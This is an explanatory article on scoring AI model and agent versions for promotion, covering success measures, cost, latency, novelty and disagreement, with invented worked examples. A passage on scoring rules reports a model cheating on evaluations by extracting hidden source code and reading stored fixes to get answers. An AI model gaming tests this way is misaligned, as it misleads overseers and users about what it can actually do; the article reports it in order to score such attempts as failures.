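# Deciding whether an AI model may be promoted: scoring utility, cost, latency, novelty, disagreement and risk

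## What is being decided and what the six scores mean

A promotion decision determines whether a new version of an AI model or agent may move to a higher status, for example by replacing the version now in service or joining the pool from which developers build later versions. In a release pipeline, the series of tests that a company runs before it ships a change, people usually make the decision or at least sign off on it. In a self-improvement loop, an AI agent rewrites part of its own program, a test suite scores the result, and software applies a fixed rule to keep or discard the change.

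A benchmark score alone is a poor basis for deciding whether to promote a model. A new version can solve more tasks but also cost more, answer more slowly, break things that used to work, or do harm more often. Six measurements cover most of these concerns: utility, cost, latency, novelty, disagreement and risk.

### Candidate, incumbent, gate, archive

The **incumbent** is the model or agent now in service. The **candidate** is the new version under consideration. The **gate** is the rule and tests used to promote a candidate, hold it for review or reject it. The **archive** is the collection of earlier versions from which new ones may be developed.

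A new version of an agent does not have to include a new model. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, *A* = (*M*, *H*), where *M* is the model and *H* is the **harness**: the prompts, tools and control code that turn the model's outputs into actions. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also includes memory, sandboxes, permission boundaries and feedback channels. A candidate may therefore behave differently from the incumbent even if both use exactly the same model, and a gate that scored only the model would not detect the difference. In one experiment in *Beneath the Surface*, changes to the harness alone raised an agent's average success on 97 banking tasks from 27.4% to 32.9%, and raised the cost of running it by about 15%.

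### Three kinds of promotion

Promoting an agent can mean adding it to the archive, using it as a parent for later versions, or putting it into live use. These are separate decisions, and a self-improvement loop may make all three about the same agent in one run.

Admission to the archive is usually the easiest to get. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own code. A new agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it outperforms no other agent. It is kept because a mediocre agent may be a "stepping stone", with a feature that proves useful several generations later. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran a version without the archive that always built on its most recent agent. It did worse than the full system, which improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software-repair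 tasks. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same entry test.

Choosing a parent determines where the next round of effort goes, and scores begin to matter at this step. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Weng and colleagues multiply performance by the square root of novelty and take the agents with the highest products, so at the same performance, quadrupling an agent's novelty only doubles its product. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), on agents that do machine-learning engineering, describes a rule that uses the validation score, the improvement over the strongest parent, and the novelty of the agent's family of methods.

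Live use exposes real users to whatever the agent does, and someone has to pay for the agent and wait for it on every task. Cost and latency matter much less while an agent is only stored in the archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for admitting agents to the archive and selecting parents include neither factor, which is defensible for a search but would be strange for a product. In *Beneath the Surface*, eight of the eleven evolved agents that became more reliable also cost more per attempt than the agents they started from.

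So the same score can matter for one promotion and hardly at all for another. Novelty helps an agent become a parent in some of these systems, but it doesn't matter to a customer who wants an invoice corrected. Even the benchmark score, which looks relevant everywhere, can mean different things in different promotions. The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent better at coding is also better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption by measuring how well the scores that guide a search predict an agent's "metaproductivity", roughly how good its descendants turn out to be. For two earlier methods that choose parents by benchmark score, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44. Their own measure, which pools an agent's passes and failures with those of all its descendants,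 reached 0.63 and 0.78. Using descendants' results gives that measure an advantage in predicting how good they are, so the low correlations for the benchmark scores are more informative.

*Beneath the Surface* gives more mixed evidence on whether an agent's current performance predicts how good a parent it will be. The researchers took four pools of four evolved agents, let every agent produce three candidates by the same process, and recorded the average gain over the parent. In none of the four pools did the highest-scoring agent produce the largest gain. This is weak evidence against choosing parents by score, because the top scorer would miss in all four pools about 32% of the time if the best parent were random, and an agent that already scores high has less room to gain. A comparison of selection rules from existing systems, which use scores from the tasks available during the search,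 is more informative. On the banking tasks, these rules did worse than chance, picking the best parent 17.5% and 8.8% of the time with the two harnesses tested, against 25% for a random pick. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 coding tasks, they were a useful guide, picking the best parent 59.5% and 55.7% of the time.

Strict limits on regression make more sense for replacing a live agent than for admitting a candidate to the archive. A company that replaces a live agent has good reason to demand that the new one lose almost nothing the old one could do. *Beneath the Surface* applied such a demand to admission by replaying the decisions over sixteen stored pools, requiring higher average success and an average regression of at most 0.05 against the incumbent. The original rules had kept the best candidate in fifteen pools, and the strict rule kept it in six. Some of that drop is unavoidable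 because a strict rule keeps fewer candidates of every sort. After an adjustment for the number kept, strictness hurt with one harness and helped with the other. Still, missing the best candidate in nine more pools is a serious loss for an archive, where a regression harms no user.

### The six dimensions

Four of the scores need only the candidate, a set of tests and a meter:

- *Utility* is how well the candidate does the work it is for, such as the share of tasks it completes, and higher is better.
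- *Cost* is what a task consumes, usually in dollars, and lower is better.
- *Latency* is how long a user waits, and lower is better; engineers often report **p95 latency**, the response time that 95% of requests do not exceed.
- *Risk* is how often, and how badly, the candidate causes harm or breaks a safety rule, and lower is better.

A laboratory could measure utility, cost, latency and risk on the first agent ever built, but novelty and disagreement are defined only by comparison with other versions.

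*Novelty* is how far a candidate differs from existing versions. In *Group-Evolving Agents* it is the average distance between an agent and its nearest neighbours in the archive, where two agents are close if they solve the same tasks. An agent's novelty can therefore fall without any change to the agent, because a similar one has joined the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses the word more loosely, giving a "novelty bonus" to agents that have few children. This bonus reflects how little the search has explored an agent and does not measure how unusual the agent is.

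*Disagreement* is how often the candidate and another version, normally the incumbent, get different results on the same task. Utility does not measure it. One evolved agent in *Beneath the Surface* improved its average success on the banking tasks by 5.2 points. Over eight attempts at each task, it solved 13 tasks that its starting version had never solved, but failed every time on 10 that the starting version had solved at least once. The **negative flip rate**, a common measure of harmful disagreement, is the share of all tasks that the incumbent gets right and the candidate gets wrong.

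A higher novelty or disagreement score can be good or bad, depending on how the candidate will be used. In an archive, a candidate that succeeds where the others fail is valuable even if it fails where they succeed. GEPA, one of the methods that *Beneath the Surface* compares, keeps candidates with complementary strengths for this reason. In live use, failing where the previous model succeeded breaks functions that people relied on. These negative flips are by definition unwelcome, though a team may accept some of them to get larger gains.

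No standard list of dimensions exists, and no published gate appears to score all six together. *RAGWarrant* (Krueger, Krause and Pocquette, 2026) comes fairly close, with a gate that weighs quality, cost, latency and risk for retrieval-augmented generation systems, which look up documents before they answer. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) scores five dimensions, including task success, p95 latency and safety, but leaves out cost, novelty and disagreement. The parent rule of Weng and colleagues uses only performance and novelty. Evidence about the six together therefore has to come from systems that each use a few of them.

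### Three roles for a score

A candidate's **evaluation vector** is its list of scores, one per dimension. Once a team has this vector, it must still decide how to use each score. In *ML Compass*, Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) complain that evaluation frameworks mostly report scores without giving guidance for the ordinary case, in which no model scores best on every dimension.

A score can serve as an **objective**, where any improvement counts in the candidate's favor. It can also be a **limit**, which the candidate must meet but gets no credit for exceeding, or a **diagnostic**, which is reported but doesn't affect the decision. *RAGWarrant*, by Krueger and colleagues, allows all three uses: a team may combine a metric with others into a declared composite, use it as a separate hard gate, or keep it only for diagnosis. A hard gate enforces a **hard limit**, which a candidate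 must meet regardless of its gains on other dimensions. A candidate that leaks test data or fails a security check is therefore ineligible even if it costs less to run.

Kar, Zonunpuia and Ralte (2026), in *Towards AGI*, put objectives and limits into one compact problem. Their system clones an agent, trains the clone, and replaces the original once the clone is good enough. In slightly simplified notation:

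maximise E[Σ *r*] subject to Δ ≥ ε, Σ *c* ≤ *C*, Pr(unsafe) ≤ δ

Here *r* is the reward for each task, Δ is the clone's lead over the original on validation tasks, ε is the smallest lead that counts, *c* is the cost of each tool the system generates, *C* is the budget for them, and δ is the highest tolerable probability of unsafe behaviour. The system as a whole tries to maximise utility, which is also a condition for promotion. A lead of ε meets that condition, and a larger lead gives the clone no further advantage.

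The same dimension can be an objective in one promotion rule and a constraint in another. Digalakis and colleagues maximise users' value and place constraints on cost and compliance. The main promotion rule in *RAGWarrant* nearly reverses this, requiring cost or latency to improve while quality need only stay within a stated margin of the incumbent's. A candidate that answered far better but ran neither cheaper nor faster would fail that rule. This suits a team looking for savings, but makes no sense if users are complaining about wrong answers. The roles therefore depend on what the team wants to achieve, and the team should assign them before seeing any results. Otherwise it could pick a dimension on which its favourite did well and make that the objective. Krueger and colleagues freeze their criteria before the confirming tests for a similar reason.

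*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate, in use at an Italian consulting firm, that assigns every metric one of three modes. A failed metric in "block" mode stops the release, one in "review" mode sends the case to a person, and one in "observe" mode is only a diagnostic and has no influence. The team that configures the gate cannot make every metric a diagnostic, because a short fixed list overrides the modes. For example, a leak of personal data blocks the release even if somebody set that metric to "observe" by mistake.

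The other complication is that people may well act on scores that are only diagnostic for the software. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one layer of tests acts as the automatic gate and two more produce reports that people consult when they decide on a release. A team that calls a score diagnostic should make clear whether the score is excluded only from the automatic gate or from people's decisions as well.

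### An example to carry along

The following numbers are invented. An agent is in service, and three candidates could replace it. One team has tested all of them on the same 1,000 tasks and then on 1,000 adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour.

| | Success on 1,000 tasks | Cost per task | p95 latency | Novelty (0 to 1) | Negative flip rate | Unsafe outcomes in 1,000 adversarial tests |
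|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80% | $0.10 | 4.0 s | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| Candidate A | 86% | $0.18 | 6.0 s | 0.10 | 4% | 4 |
| Candidate B | 82% | $0.06 | 3.0 s | 0.20 | 3% | 3 |
| Candidate C | 90% | $0.12 | 4.5 s | 0.60 | 9% | 20 |

The incumbent automatically scores zero on novelty, because the archive already holds it, and zero on disagreement, because it cannot disagree with itself. Because of these zeros, any candidate that breaks even one working task is worse than the incumbent on one dimension. None of the three candidates therefore achieves Pareto dominance, which means being at least as good as the incumbent on every dimension and better on at least one.

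The flip rates also reflect regressions, which the success rates don't show separately. Candidate A solves 100 tasks that the incumbent fails but fails 40 that the incumbent solves, for a net gain of 60. For B, the figures are 50 and 30. Candidate C solves 190 of the 200 tasks that the incumbent fails, but it fails 90 that the incumbent solves and produces five times as many unsafe outcomes.

Which of the models, if any, should go into service? Would the answer be the same if we were choosing one to keep in the archive, or one to be the parent of the next generation?

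## Measuring utility, cost and latency

The table lists a single success rate, cost per task and p95 latency for each model. Those numbers depend on how many times the team ran each task, which harness it used, what it counted as success and how long it let the model reason. Changing any of these can reverse the ranking of two candidates.

### Success over repeated runs

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail the same task on the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. Suppose a test has *n* tasks and the agent attempts each one *k* times. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt *j* at task *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails. Two common measures of utility are then:

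Avg@k = (1/*nk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

Pass@k = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

**Avg@k** is the share of all attempts that succeed, and it estimates what a user gets from one attempt. **Pass@k** is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. The two can rank candidates differently, as in this invented test of ten tasks with four attempts at each:

| | Results | Avg@4 | Pass@4 | Solved all four times |
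|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | Solves six tasks every time and four never | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic agent | Solves every task in two attempts out of four | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Pass@4 is the right measure if there is a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. A coding agent with a thorough test suite can try four times and submit whichever version passes, so the erratic agent would be the better choice. An agent that answers customers gets one unchecked attempt, which favours the steady agent. For work that repeats every day, such as paying invoices, the last column may be the most relevant. It is a severe standard, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt gets through 20 attempts without a failure only 12% of the time.

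Pass@k also rises with *k*, so two Pass@k scores are comparable only at the same *k*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds on 20% of attempts therefore reaches 89% at *k* = 10. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses Pass@k to decide whether a model can solve a given mathematics or science question, and average success to describe the model's overall performance.

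### The harness and the scoring rule

A success rate depends on the harness and the scoring rule as well as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best score with each of two harnesses on the same set of games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

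The different amounts of reasoning used in these two runs cannot explain the gap. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best score in the other harness.

An earlier model had shown the same pattern. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

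On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's 99.9% came from the other harness, which added 37 points.

A candidate for promotion should be tested in the harness it will use in service. ARC Prize has good reason to keep a plain, shared harness, because it compares models from rival companies, but a company replacing its own agent only needs to know how the candidate will perform in its own service. If engineers tuned the current harness to the incumbent, the candidate may look worse in it than it is. A team willing to change the harness along with the model should test the new model and harness together.

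The scoring rule can matter just as much. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

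- As failures, METR's standard rule, they give a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours).
- If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours).
- As successes, they put it beyond 270 hours.

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Discarding the suspect attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the horizon. For a promotion gate, counting cheating as failure is usually the best rule, because a user who wants a program repaired gains nothing from a model that finds the answer key. The team should choose the rule in advance and apply it to the incumbent as well. If a language model does the grading, its errors also affect the score.

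Cheating can also make extra reasoning look more useful than it is. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, an agent could find the correct fix in the project's stored history. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low reasoning effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort ("xhigh"). When they removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

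### Cost per token, per attempt and per solved task

People use "cost" for three different figures. The *price per token* is what a provider charges for each small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The *cost per attempt* multiplies the prices by the tokens used:

cost per attempt = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + any tool charges

The *cost per solved task* is the total amount spent, including on failures, divided by the number of successes. If every attempt costs about the same, this is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate.

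The price per token is a poor guide to the other two because models and settings differ in how many tokens they use. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for improving prompts automatically, criticizes earlier methods for measuring cost by prompt length, since a short prompt can lead to a long, expensive answer. Its method weights input and output tokens separately. Input can also become expensive with agents, because each call to the model resends the task history. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that raising effort from low to xhigh roughly doubled the number of calls, from 14.7 to 28.4, and increased input charges from $0.17 to $0.60 per task.

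A model that costs more per attempt can cost less per solved task. Suppose Model A costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while Model B costs $0.30 and succeeds 90% of the time. Over 1,000 tasks, Model A costs $100 and solves 200, or $0.50 per solved task. Model B costs $300 and solves 900, or $0.33 per solved task. If noticing each failure also takes $0.50 of someone's time, the gap widens to $2.50 per solved task for Model A and $0.39 for Model B.

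A model can score well on cost per solved task by solving only easy tasks cheaply. The measure is also an average, and a team considering an upgrade needs to know what the additional successes cost. In the running example, the incumbent costs 12.5 cents per solved task, and candidates A, B and C cost 20.9, 7.3 and 13.3 cents. Over 1,000 tasks, A costs $80 more than the incumbent and solves 60 more, so each extra solution costs $1.33. C costs $20 more and solves 100 more, at 20 cents each. A firm that earns 50 cents per solved task would earn less by switching to A, even though A's average cost is below 50 cents.

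The definition of "solved" can change the ranking again. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran eighteen models on 507 business-workflow tasks, 20 times each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127, but ranked third on total cost divided by the number of tasks solved in all 20 trials. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth on the first measure but second on the stricter one. A company that needs the same job done correctly every day might prefer Astra, though the stricter measure depends heavily on the number of trials, since models solve fewer tasks every time when there are more trials.

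### Are models getting cheaper?

Prices change between one promotion decision and the next, and researchers disagree about how fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the best-value models. Meanwhile, the cost of running the highest-scoring model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen at once because, for example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but the next small gain in performance takes a hundred times as much computation, the best result costs ten times as much.

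*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a slower fall. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the posted price of a given model fell by about 7% a year. Adjusted for capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Zhu's data do not show whether the price per completed task rose or fell, and the current version of the paper withdraws an earlier per-task result. The main problem is that token counts were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports a much steeper fall of 13-fold a year. Zhu's per-task data cannot test that estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier behind it.

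Much of this disagreement comes from what each study holds constant. Costs fall steeply for a buyer who always moves to the cheapest adequate model, but rise for one who always takes the best model. Some disagreement remains, because Zhu found that even for the cheapest capable models, the price per token fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on how capable the models had to be, whereas a factor of 5 to 10 is a fall of 80% to 90%. Redwood Research attributes the rising cost per task at the frontier to models completing longer tasks, and estimates that the hardest work they complete half the time costs roughly 3% of what a human would cost.

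The 7% figure is the most useful of these results for deciding whether to promote a model. A company that keeps its incumbent model gets almost no benefit from falling prices, because the savings come with new models. It can't predict from a general trend how much a particular candidate will save, so it should run the candidate and the incumbent on its own tasks in the same week and compare their costs at the prices it actually pays, including discounts.

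### One-off costs

Running cost recurs with every task, while the costs of finding a candidate, testing it and switching to it come once. Mixing them would make a good candidate look bad simply because its developers had searched for a long time. Money spent on the search is gone whether or not the candidate is promoted, so it should not count against promotion, though it does matter when a team decides whether to search again.

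The savings from switching models have to cover the remaining one-off costs. Suppose final testing and migration to candidate B would cost $20,000. B saves 4 cents per task, so the company would break even after 500,000 tasks, or 50 days at 10,000 tasks a day. That is worthwhile if B stays in service for a year, but much less attractive if another model will replace it in two months.

A candidate that is expensive to run is also expensive to test. Xie, He and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Which Model for Which Role?*, which studies workflows where different models fill different roles, such as planner and solver. They evaluate each combination as a whole, because one model's output affects what the next one does. Some workflows allow up to 1,681 combinations. Their method weighs what another batch of tests might reveal against the cost of running that batch. Across eight benchmarks,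 it found a substantial part of the best quality-cost combinations for about 10% of the cost of testing everything, and most of them for 30%.

### Latency and its tail

Average latency can hide the long waits that users remember. Suppose one agent answers every request in 4 seconds, and another answers 90% of requests in 2 seconds and the rest in 22. Both average 4 seconds, but their p95 latencies are 4 and 22 seconds. Slow responses matter even more for an agent that makes many calls in sequence. If each call has a 5% chance of being slow and a task needs 20 calls, 64% of tasks will include at least one slow call.

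Long outputs and heavy load both lengthen the tail of the latency distribution. A language model writes one token after another, so at 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds and a 3,000-token answer takes a minute. Hidden reasoning tokens add to this time. In the simplest queue model, with a single server and random arrivals, the average time to get an answer is the average processing time divided by the share of the server's capacity that is free. If processing takes 2 seconds on average, an answer takes 4 seconds on average when the server is half busy and 20 when it is 90% busy. Real AI servers process several requests together, so the exact numbers differ, but waits still grow sharply as a server nears capacity.

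A test with short prompts on an idle server can give a lower p95 latency than users will see when the server is busy. The team should replay a sample of its intended traffic, with the same mix of short and long requests and the same number arriving at once. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) reports p50, p95 and p99 latency for the full trip from request to response. It also reports the time until the first token appears, which is what a user notices when the answer arrives word by word. The paper points out that the speed of a model behind a provider's interface depends on the provider's servers and the network, which the customer does not control. These conditions may change from day to day, so it is better to alternate requests between the incumbent and the candidate than to test them on different days.

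Some teams convert waiting time into money. Sun and colleagues add the user's time to the total cost, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, a cheaper way of running the model saved 4.8% before they counted waiting time and 19.5% after, because waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost. This hourly rate is fair for someone who sits watching the screen, but far too high for an agent that works overnight. It also cannot represent a deadline, after which the answer may be worth nothing.

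### Comparing curves of settings

Many models now have a reasoning-effort setting, and a user can also let an agent retry after a failure. Both can buy more success for more money and time, so a candidate is really a curve of possible results. ARC Prize published Astra's results at six settings, giving the score and the total cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
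|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Surprisingly, maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, probably because a model that reasons more about a game makes fewer wasted moves. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, similarly found that more reasoning could finish a task sooner by shortening the interaction, even though each step produced more tokens. The best setting differed between its benchmarks, and the fastest agents for a given score were not always the cheapest.

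On other tasks, extra effort is mostly wasted. On Terminal-Bench tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, Sun and colleagues found that going from low to xhigh effort multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. More effort doesn't always raise the success rate either. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, but each task ran only once per setting, so chance could easily explain the difference. In *CAE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to write engineering-simulation programs, there is a clearer reason for such drops, because higher effort can use up the benchmark's time limit. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Luna scored 42.25 at xhigh effort and 38.18 at maximum effort, where it submitted no program for 17 tasks.

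Retries also trade higher cost and latency for a higher success rate. Suppose a model costs $0.10 and takes 5 seconds per attempt, succeeds 60% of the time, and can try once more whenever a reliable check reports a failure. If the attempts are independent, success rises to 84% and the average cost to $0.14. But 40% of users now wait 10 seconds, so p95 latency doubles. Sun and colleagues tested a version that starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only after a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, this raised success from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4% compared with always using the highest effort. The higher success is not very surprising, since the agent gets a second attempt whenever the benchmark's own checker reports a failure. The saving is more impressive, but four of the eight models cost more this way, and many real tasks have no such checker.

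At which setting, then, should a team compare a candidate with the incumbent? The usual mistake is to test the new model at its highest setting against the old one at whatever setting it happens to use. Suppose the team in the running example tests the incumbent and candidate A at three settings each:

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 76%, $0.06, 3.0 s | **80%, $0.10, 4.0 s** | 84%, $0.17, 5.5 s |
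| Candidate A | 79%, $0.08, 3.2 s | 83%, $0.12, 4.4 s | **86%, $0.18, 6.0 s** |

The bold entries are from the original table, where A led by 6 points. Running the incumbent at high effort closes 4 points of that gap, so the new model adds roughly 2 points at about the same cost.

It is sensible to start from the limits of the service. If these are 12 cents per task and a p95 latency of 4.5 seconds, the company should compare the models using each one's most successful setting within both limits. Here that is medium effort for both, and A leads by 3 points. A company that mainly wants to save money can instead fix the success rate it needs and compare the cheapest setting of each model that reaches it. In either case, the team should choose the settings on one set of tasks and run the final comparison on another, because part of the best setting's lead is often due to luck.

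## Scoring novelty and disagreement

Because novelty and disagreement are comparisons, their scores depend on which agents the team compares and on what counts as a difference between them.

### Three measures called novelty

Weng and colleagues, *Hyperagents* and *Frontis-MA1* all include a term called novelty in their rules for choosing parents. Weng and colleagues calculate it from the tasks an agent solves, *Hyperagents* from the number of children the agent has, and *Frontis-MA1* from the type of method the agent uses.

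In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng and colleagues give every agent a list with a 1 for each test task it solves and a 0 for each it fails. They then take the cosine distance between two agents' lists, which for ones and zeros works out as:

distance = 1 − (tasks both solve) / √(tasks one solves × tasks the other solves)

If two agents solve 30 tasks each and have 24 in common, the distance is 1 − 24/30 = 0.2. Novelty averages this distance over an agent's four nearest neighbours, and the rule for choosing parents is then:

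score = performance × √novelty

An agent with a performance of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. One with a performance of 0.50 and a novelty of 0.49 scores 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the weaker agent ranks first.

Weng and colleagues call novelty a "mild bias" that does not dominate performance. The square root does weaken the bias. Without the root, the weaker agent would lead by 63% instead of 17%. But novelty still overturns a ten-point lead in performance in this example. How often that happens depends on how widely performance and novelty vary across the archive. If performance ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, it can change the score by a factor of 1.4. If novelty ranges from 0.04 to 0.36, it can change the score by a factor of 3 even after the square root, and will decide most of the ranking. Because the score is a product, very low novelty also makes it very low. An agent with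 four exact copies in the archive has a novelty of zero, so it scores zero however well it performs.

The distance also treats failing a task as a way of being different. Suppose an archive holds five agents tested on 50 tasks. Four of them solve the same 40 tasks, and the fifth solves only 30 of those 40. The fifth is at a distance of 0.13 from each of the others, so it scores 0.60 × √0.13 = 0.22. Each of the four strong agents has three identical neighbours and one at 0.13, so its novelty is 0.03 and its score is 0.15. The worst agent ranks first, although it can do nothing that the others cannot. This is an extreme case, because real agents rarely solve exactly the same tasks. A team could avoid the problem by counting only the tasks that an agent solves and its neighbours fail.

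*Hyperagents* weights each potential parent by a performance term divided by one plus its number of working children. The performance term follows an S-shaped curve centred on the average score of the three best agents, so an agent at that average gets 0.5 and one ten points below it gets 0.27. Once the stronger agent has one working child, its weight falls to 0.25, and the weaker agent becomes the more likely parent if it has none.

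The agents in *Frontis-MA1* write machine-learning programs, and software sorts these programs into broad families of methods. A program's novelty is 1/√(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of other programs in the records from the same family. One program that combined decision trees with a neural network had a novelty of 0.577, which means two others shared its family. The rule for choosing parents uses a weighted sum of a program's novelty, its score and its improvement over its own parent. A strong program from a crowded family therefore remains a likely parent, which would not be true if the rule multiplied these terms.

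Two test cases show how far apart the three measures are:

| | An exact copy of an agent that has many children | An agent with a rare skill and many children |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Lowered, because the original is at distance zero | High |
| *Hyperagents* | The maximum, because the copy has no children yet | Low |
| *Frontis-MA1* | Low if the family is common | High only if the skill comes from an uncommon family |

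When generating training data, *Frontis-MA1* also uses a term that falls as a parent has more children. It calls this term "cooling", a name that would also suit the bonus in *Hyperagents*.

### The case for keeping weaker agents

The interest in novelty comes from evolutionary computation, where researchers found that rewarding progress alone could trap a search. Suppose a program earns a reward for moving a robot closer to the exit of a maze. It may drive the robot into a dead end beside the exit and stay there, because leaving the dead end means first moving away from the exit. **Novelty search**, developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, instead rewards behaviour that earlier attempts did not show, and some of that behaviour leads towards the exit.

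**Quality-diversity** methods look for solutions that are both good and different from one another. One of the best known is MAP-Elites, by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune. It divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution in each, so a mediocre solution is kept if nothing better behaves in the same way. Clune later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, whose archives of "stepping stones" apply the same idea to agents that edit their own code.

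There is good evidence that an archive helps such agents. *Hyperagents* compared its full system with one in which each new agent replaced the last. On a test of designing rewards for a simulated robot, the median score was 0.372 with the archive and 0.116 without it. On a test of predicting whether conferences accepted papers, the scores were 0.710 and 0.0. The second gap exaggerates the benefit, because the starting agent scored zero only for putting its answers in the wrong format.

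The evidence for scoring novelty is much weaker than the evidence for keeping an archive. In another experiment in *Hyperagents*, every version kept the archive and only the rule for choosing parents changed. From a starting average of 0.030 over the same two tests, random choice reached 0.428, a rule that the agents could rewrite reached 0.491, and the handwritten rule with the bonus for few children reached 0.532. With five runs of each, none of the differences between the rules was statistically significant, and random choice achieved almost 80% of the handwritten rule's improvement. The agents that could rewrite the rule added a bonus for parents with few children in every run, but this is a standard technique that the underlying model may have learned in training.

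Weng and colleagues' best agent solved 71.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced as many agents. This result doesn't settle the matter either, because their agents also shared experience with each other, which probably explains more of the gap. Of nine useful tools that the researchers tracked, the best agent in the sharing system had eight and the best agent in the comparison system had five. Other branches of the comparison system's archive had explored the missing four, but its best agent had no way to get them. This suggests that variety in an archive helps little unless later agents can build on it.

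*Frontis-MA1* raises a similar problem. With the same model, its search method won medals on 60.61% of tasks, against 53.03% for an earlier method that chose parents mainly by score. The difference is 5 medals in 66 attempts, and it may not come from the choice of parents alone, because the new method also changed the agents' memory.

Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, isolated the choice of parents more cleanly, although they worked with simulated robots and not language models. Their archive favours a solution if it behaves differently from the solutions that perform at least as well. They compared random parents with two levels of preference for high performers:

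- The moderate preference gave the best solution about 7 times the worst one's chance of becoming a parent. The results matched random choice.
- The strong preference raised that ratio to about 22,000. The quality-diversity score, which rewards good solutions across many kinds of behaviour, fell by 44% with a smaller archive and 64% with a larger one.

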